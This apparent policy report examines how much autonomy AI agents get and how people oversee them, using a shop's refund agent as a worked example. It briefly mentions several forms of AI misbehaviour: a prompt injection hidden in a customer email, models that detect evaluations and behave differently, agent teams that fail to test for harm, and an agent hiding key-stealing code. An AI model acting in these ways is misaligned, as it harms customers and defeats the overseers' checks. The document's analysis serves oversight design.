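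If the agent's referrals are no better than chance, its mistakes on those 9,000 requests cost $3,600. But the clerk would have missed some of them in setup B too. The loss that setup D adds is only the part the clerk would have prevented:

added loss = $3,600 × share of errors the clerk would have caught

Setup B is cheaper if this exceeds $2,250, so the clerk must catch more than 62.5% of the errors. The table shows what would happen if the clerk did as well as the people in the experiments.

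| Experiment | Share caught | Cheaper setup | Monthly difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dangerous commands | 13.6% | D | $1,760 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, first round | 27.8% | D | $1,250 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45.0% | D | $630 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, second round | 51.4% | D | $400 |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies*, every action | 59.6% | D | $100 |
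| Hossain and colleagues, full information | 75.8% | B | $480 |

These catch rates come from different tasks, so the shop should measure its own. It could add fake bad refunds to the clerk's queue, use software to block their payment, and tell the clerk that it runs such tests. If the clerk caught 150 of 200, the true catch rate would probably be between 69% and 80%, enough to justify setup B. The shop should also count the good refunds that the clerk refuses, which the calculation leaves out.

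The shop could also check only its larger refunds. Each check costs 25 cents. If 1% of refunds are wrong and the clerk catches half of those, checking saves an average of half a cent per dollar refunded. Checking then pays for itself on refunds above $50, if large refunds are wrong as often as small ones.

A rare large loss can change which setup is cheaper. A $60,000 weekend fault once in ten years adds an average of $500 a month to setup D's cost. If the clerk's approval would have prevented that fault in setup B, B is cheaper as long as the clerk catches more than about 49% of ordinary mistakes. A shop that could not survive losing $60,000 at once might reasonably choose B even if the clerk caught fewer. Anthropic similarly recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves rather than rely on its automated check.

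Approval would not prevent every such fault. If the payment software repeated payments the clerk had already approved, the clerk could not refuse the copies. A spending limit may protect the shop better and cost less. The shop receives about 330 requests a day, so its software could pause all payments after 400 refunds in any 24 hours, until a person investigates. The weekend fault would then cost at most $16,000, or about $133 a month on average, and the break-even catch rate would return to about 59%.

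### Teams of agents

When several agents divide up the work, it is less clear who should notice a problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager agent gave parts of a task to eight programmer agents. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model.

In one task, they built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less with two less capable models.

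On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. An assessor therefore cannot predict a team's behavior by testing one agent, or even by testing the same team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete system, notice harmful results and try to fix them. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker in the news task.

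The most reliable remedy was for the project manager to write a safety specification for the whole system and name one agent as safety lead, with the authority to change any part of the work. Naming a lead without the specification also helped, though less consistently. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every agent that it was responsible for safety. This suggests that one agent needs both the responsibility for safety and the power to act on it.

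The study covers only Claude models and assumes that the single agent chose correctly between safety and cost, but its lesson is still useful for the shop. If one agent reads complaints, another looks up orders and a third sends payments, each could do its part correctly while the team refunds the same parcel twice. The shop should make one agent the safety lead, which would check each refund as a whole and be able to hold the payment. This would not lower the team's autonomy level, because the safety lead is not a person. The shop should also name an employee who receives the lead's warnings and can stop the whole team.

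### Autonomy certificates

A buyer often cannot tell whether an agent's approval rules work as its developer describes. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, issued by an independent body that would check the developer's description and set the highest level of autonomy at which the agent may operate. The developer would submit its evidence as an "autonomy case". If the body's private tests contradicted the case, the developer could revise the agent or the case and try again. Any change to the model, prompts, tools or environment would require the certificate to be renewed, which could be quicker for minor changes.

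For example, the developer of an agent that issues refunds might apply for level 4, at which a person approves consequential actions. The developer's evidence could include the payment software's rule against unapproved refunds. The outside body might then try to get an unapproved refund past that rule by hiding instructions in a customer's email.

Certificates could fill a gap, since Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of 30 prominent agents. They could also help when agents from different companies work together. Feng and colleagues suggest storing an agent's certificate with its digital identity, so the shop could check whether the courier's agent needs a person's approval to settle a claim.

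Cost is one obstacle to certification, because Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation can take five rounds and many agents change too often for a certificate to last long. Large developers could afford repeated tests more easily than small ones, and frequent renewals might discourage developers from releasing safety fixes.

Gaming is a more serious problem. A developer could submit an agent with stricter settings than its customers use. The model may also behave differently if it detects the test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models are starting to reliably distinguish evaluation from deployment in experiments. Even an accurate certificate would not show whether people read what they approve. The refund agent could keep its level 4 certificate even if the clerk approved every payment in two seconds.

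There is also no organization to issue the certificates. Someone would have to choose a scale, set the pass mark and decide who pays. If developers could choose and pay their certifiers, the most lenient ones might attract the most business.

A narrower certificate seems more practical for now. It could be limited to controls that neither the agent nor the customer can disable, such as a spending cap, a block on unapproved payments, and an off-switch. Testers could inspect and attack these controls directly, so the result would depend less on whether the model behaved well during the test.

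## Measuring autonomy in use and reassessing the system

An autonomy level that was right at release can be wrong within weeks, because users change settings, developers replace models and reviewers start to skim. An organisation can notice this only by measuring what the agent and the people around it do.

### Anthropic's study of agents in use

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic could follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API. These calls came from thousands of customers, but Anthropic could examine each one only in isolation. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records, so Claude classified them.

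The researchers timed each turn in Claude Code, from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests it fell because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people came back from the holidays to more limited work tasks.

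People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of checking each step. But they may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who disliked working this way may have stopped before their 750th session.

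Claude often stopped on its own, without being interrupted. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of its stops, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and only 11% were to request approval.

### Risk and autonomy in a million tool calls

Of the sampled tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

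Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means that a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. Autonomy is low when the agent seems to follow explicit instructions and high when it seems to operate independently. Anthropic grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. These are some of the groups with high risk or high autonomy:

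| Type of action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys in an ordinary-looking feature | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

The steps have no fixed criteria, so the scores are useful only for comparing actions with one another. The scores also differ from the OECD's levels. An agent that retrieves a patient's records on request scores only 3.2, but if nobody has to approve the retrieval, its action autonomy would be high on the OECD's scale.

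When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications, it found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it reported no involvement. The 73% is therefore an upper limit, and Claude detected no human involvement in at least a quarter of the calls. Some of those calls may have had a reviewer Anthropic could not see. Anthropic also could not tell whether the trades were real, and it believes many of the riskiest calls were security tests.

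Counting calls in isolation can make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose the refund agent handles each refund with eight lookups, one message and one payment. Only one in ten of its calls moves money, even though every refund does. The sample also covers only one company's models, and nearly half of it is software engineering, so the 0.8% figure is a poor guide to how often a customer-service agent does something irreversible.

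### Why running time is a poor measure

A long turn does not necessarily mean high autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and an agent that divides its work among sub-agents may too, but neither change gives people more control. A slow database makes a turn longer without reducing anyone's control. The refund agent takes the same time to decide a request in all four setups.

Companies also count time differently. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied OpenAI's Codex, a rival to Claude Code, and added up the time of all the agents a person ran in a day. In June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex ran 2.5 hours of agent time a day. The 99th percentile was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents working almost around the clock. These totals cannot be compared with the length of Anthropic's turns.

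The number of agents a person runs at once is more informative, because the person has to divide their attention among them. Johnston and colleagues found that 28.6% of users inside OpenAI ran five or more at once at some point in a week. About two-thirds of users outside the company never ran more than one at a time.

Autonomy can also be measured by who makes the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, about how to carry out the plan. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, with about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. These measures are closer to autonomy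 than running time is, but they do not show whether the user could have stopped a harmful action.

### Whether models could handle more autonomy

For three main reasons, Anthropic concluded from its February study that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them.

The longest turns grew steadily, with no jumps when new models came out. This suggests that both users' habits and the agent's capability limited how long turns lasted, but it does not suggest that even longer turns would have gone well.

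Anthropic also compared the longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours. It acknowledged that the two numbers are not directly comparable, since a time horizon measures how long tasks take humans rather than how long the model runs. If a model did five hours of human work in 42 minutes, the two numbers would be consistent.

The third reason came from Anthropic staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the tool's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models could explain both changes even if no capacity went unused.

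Later data show people delegating more. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), 25.6% of sampled individual Codex users made at least one request in May 2026 that a model estimated would have taken a person more than eight hours. The figure counts requests whether or not Codex completed them.

Anthropic's staff now seem to have far more agent time than they can use. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents worked six times as many hours as employees, and that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

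But an agent may be waiting because it has finished, or because it needs a decision that only a person should make. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the staff study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The refund agent in setup B also spends much of its time waiting for the clerk. It could settle all 10,000 requests without the clerk, but would still get 100 of them wrong.

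Many organisations limit autonomy deliberately. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and other technology professionals, 82% of whom were worried about agents' accuracy and security. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July, 75% of respondents from organisations using autonomous agents said that their organisation let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or was preparing to within a year. In August, 56% did. Policies rarely change that much in a month, so some of the fall may come from differences between the two groups of respondents.

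Models can probably do more unsupervised programming than most users allow, since tests catch many coding mistakes. An organisation can test directly whether to allow more. It could let an agent handle a random half of some low-risk tasks alone, have a person approve the other half, and compare the cost and the number of mistakes that got through.

### The advice against mandatory approval

Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would prefer that they ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene.

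The advice suits Anthropic's business, because the company sells the use of its models and an agent that keeps waiting for approval does less work. When Anthropic announced that automated checks would replace most approval prompts by default, it advertised that business customers using the checks completed about 25% more code changes.

Its evidence for the alternative is also limited. Experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. Across all users, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns. The study does not show how many harmful actions they stopped or missed.

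Even so, people without Anthropic's commercial interest agree with part of the advice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also rejects requiring people to approve every action, because this is impossible for long tasks, and experiments have shown that people approve many dangerous requests. But the strain on overseers that Mitchell and colleagues describe could affect monitoring too, and people watching a screen full of running agents instead of answering approval prompts might just miss different problems.

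The advice is therefore sound for routine, reversible actions, but it is not a good argument against requiring approval for a few irreversible ones. Anthropic itself notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release. Reviewing a payment after it has left the account is too late to stop it. A rule that only required people to be "in a position" to intervene would also be hard to enforce unless organisations had to measure how often, how quickly and how well people intervened.

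### A monitoring plan for the refund agent

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends judging oversight by whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, how heavy their mental workload is and how well they recover from mistakes. The presence of an approval button is not enough. The shop could apply this advice with the following measures, assuming that the clerk catches 80% of the mistakes they see:

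| Measure | Expected result | When to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions the clerk approves (setup B) | 99.2% | Above 99.5% in a month |
| Refunds the clerk vetoes while at the desk (setup C) | About 0.8% | A week without any |
| Requests the agent refers (setup D) | 10% | Below 9% or above 11% in a month |
| Refunds recovered and refusals overturned | The average of the first three months | Twice that average |
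| Time from the first wrong action to the intervention | Minutes during a shift, up to a whole weekend otherwise | Longer than the shop can afford |
| Types of action missing from the assessor's record | None | The first one |

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully a clerk reviews the agent's decisions. If the agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, a careful clerk who stops 80 of them approves 99.2% of decisions, and a careless one who stops ten approves 99.9%. The rate would also rise if the agent made fewer mistakes. The shop can use its tests with fake bad refunds to tell whether a high rate comes from a careless clerk or a better agent.

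The shop should calculate the veto rate using only the refunds that come up while the clerk is at the desk. Over the whole month, the clerk in setup C vetoes only about 0.2% of refunds, and most of the difference comes from the clerk's working hours. The shop should also count refusals it overturns after a complaint as reversals. Otherwise, an agent that refused too many customers would seem to be improving.

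The shop should report the longest time to intervene as well as the median. If the clerk stopped three faults within ten minutes but a fourth ran for 60 hours over a weekend, the median would still be ten minutes or less.

New types of action are the easiest to detect automatically. Software can compare each day's tool calls with the assessor's record and report any tool, or use of a tool, that is not in it. It can also count the lookups per request. If the agent used to look up three records for each refund and now looks up nine, someone should find out why, even if its decisions are still good.

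A monthly sample of 500 decisions, in which the shop expects about five mistakes, needs an alarm level too. If the shop investigates whenever it finds 12 or more mistakes, it will get a false alarm in about one month in 200. It would notice a tripled error rate in the first month about 80% of the time, but a doubled one about 30% of the time. A lower alarm level would detect smaller changes sooner but require more investigations.

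### When to reopen the assessment

Monitoring can reveal changes that nobody announced. When the shop plans a change, it should reassess the affected parts before the change takes effect.

| Change | Example at the shop | What to reassess |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer replaces the model | Error rate, consistency and choice of referrals |
| Tool | The agent can now change delivery addresses | The record, the autonomy level of the new action and its consequences |
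| Permission | The cap on refunds rises from $200 to $1,000 | The largest possible loss |
| Memory | The agent starts to use notes from earlier requests | Data practices, and the effect of a wrong note |
| User group | The shop starts selling to businesses | Error rate and cost per error for the new customers |
| Scale | Requests rise from 10,000 to 100,000 a month | Whether the clerk still has time to check |
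| Oversight | The clerk's hours change | The autonomy level of refunds |

A supplier can also change an agent's autonomy without the customer doing anything. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans started in a mode where an automated check, not a person, reviews each action. A team that had never chosen a default could therefore go from low to high action autonomy on the OECD's scale. Customers on the Enterprise plan had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to review the change. An assessor should record the settings the rating depends on and, where the product allows it, lock them so an update cannot change them.

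In June 2026, users started 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. An organisation that reads only the supplier's documentation would not learn which mode its employees use.

Moving the same model to a different product can also change how autonomously it acts. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rates how much Claude decides by itself on a scale from 1 to 5. In conversations with a Sonnet model, the rating was 0.26 points higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat product and Cowork, its agent for office work. For blog posts, the median conversation in chat or Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

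Reusable instructions are easier to overlook. Codex users can save the steps of a task as a "skill" and share it with colleagues. Johnston and colleagues report that the share of weekly users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% to 26.6% between March and June 2026. If someone at the shop wrote a skill for handling complaints during busy periods, the agent might start offering partial refunds, which the assessor had never considered. The assessor should treat a new skill like a change to the standing instructions.

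Reassessment can also justify less oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends using data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, rather than setting its autonomy permanently. After three good months, the shop could let the agent pay refunds under $20 without approval, then measure those refunds separately. The new permission should expire on a set date, because customers and fraudsters change their behaviour even when the shop changes nothing.

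### What regulators can see from outside

The shop can collect these figures about its own agent, but a regulator needs a way to see them. Four tools could help, though in 2026 none gives a full view of the agents in use.

**Logs** let an investigator reconstruct what an agent did, who approved it and which versions of the model and software it used. But different organisations hold different parts of the record. With the refund agent, the model's developer sees the tool calls, the shop sees the approvals and the bank sees the payments. Even Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests from a customer's agent into one session. The AI Act's postponed requirements include automatic logging for high-risk systems but will not cover the refund agent. For most agents, privacy law also limits how much data an organisation can keep.

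**Agent identifiers** are labels that accompany an agent's actions and show which agent acted and for whom. If 1,000 shops rented the same refund agent and it began to issue each refund twice, a payment company could use the identifier to see that the duplicates had a common source. Without one, each shop would seem to have a separate problem. An identifier works only if other people can verify it, since a criminal could remove or forge a simple label. Others could also use an identifier to track the person behind the agent. NIST's initiative on agent standards covers identity but does not require anyone to use identifiers.

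Regulators learn from **incident reports** about failures that did not reach the press. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Both laws rely on developers to notice incidents and admit to them, and OpenAI has already failed to file one required report. Most ordinary businesses are not covered, so if the refund agent paid out $60,000 over a weekend, neither law would require the shop to report the fault.

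A regulator would also need usage data to interpret the reports, because ten incidents would be alarming in 10,000 actions but might not be in a billion. Developers could publish the number of tool calls by type each year and the share that involved a person, as Anthropic did once in its February study.

**Registers** list which systems are in use and who is responsible for them. The AI Act provides for an EU database of high-risk systems, but this also depends on the postponed requirements. The AI Agent Index lists 30 well-known products, but not the companies that deploy them. A register of every agent would be out of date as soon as someone changed a setting. Registering only agents that can cause serious or irreversible harm would be more practical. Each entry would include the name of whoever is responsible, the autonomy level of each consequential action, and the date of the last assessment.
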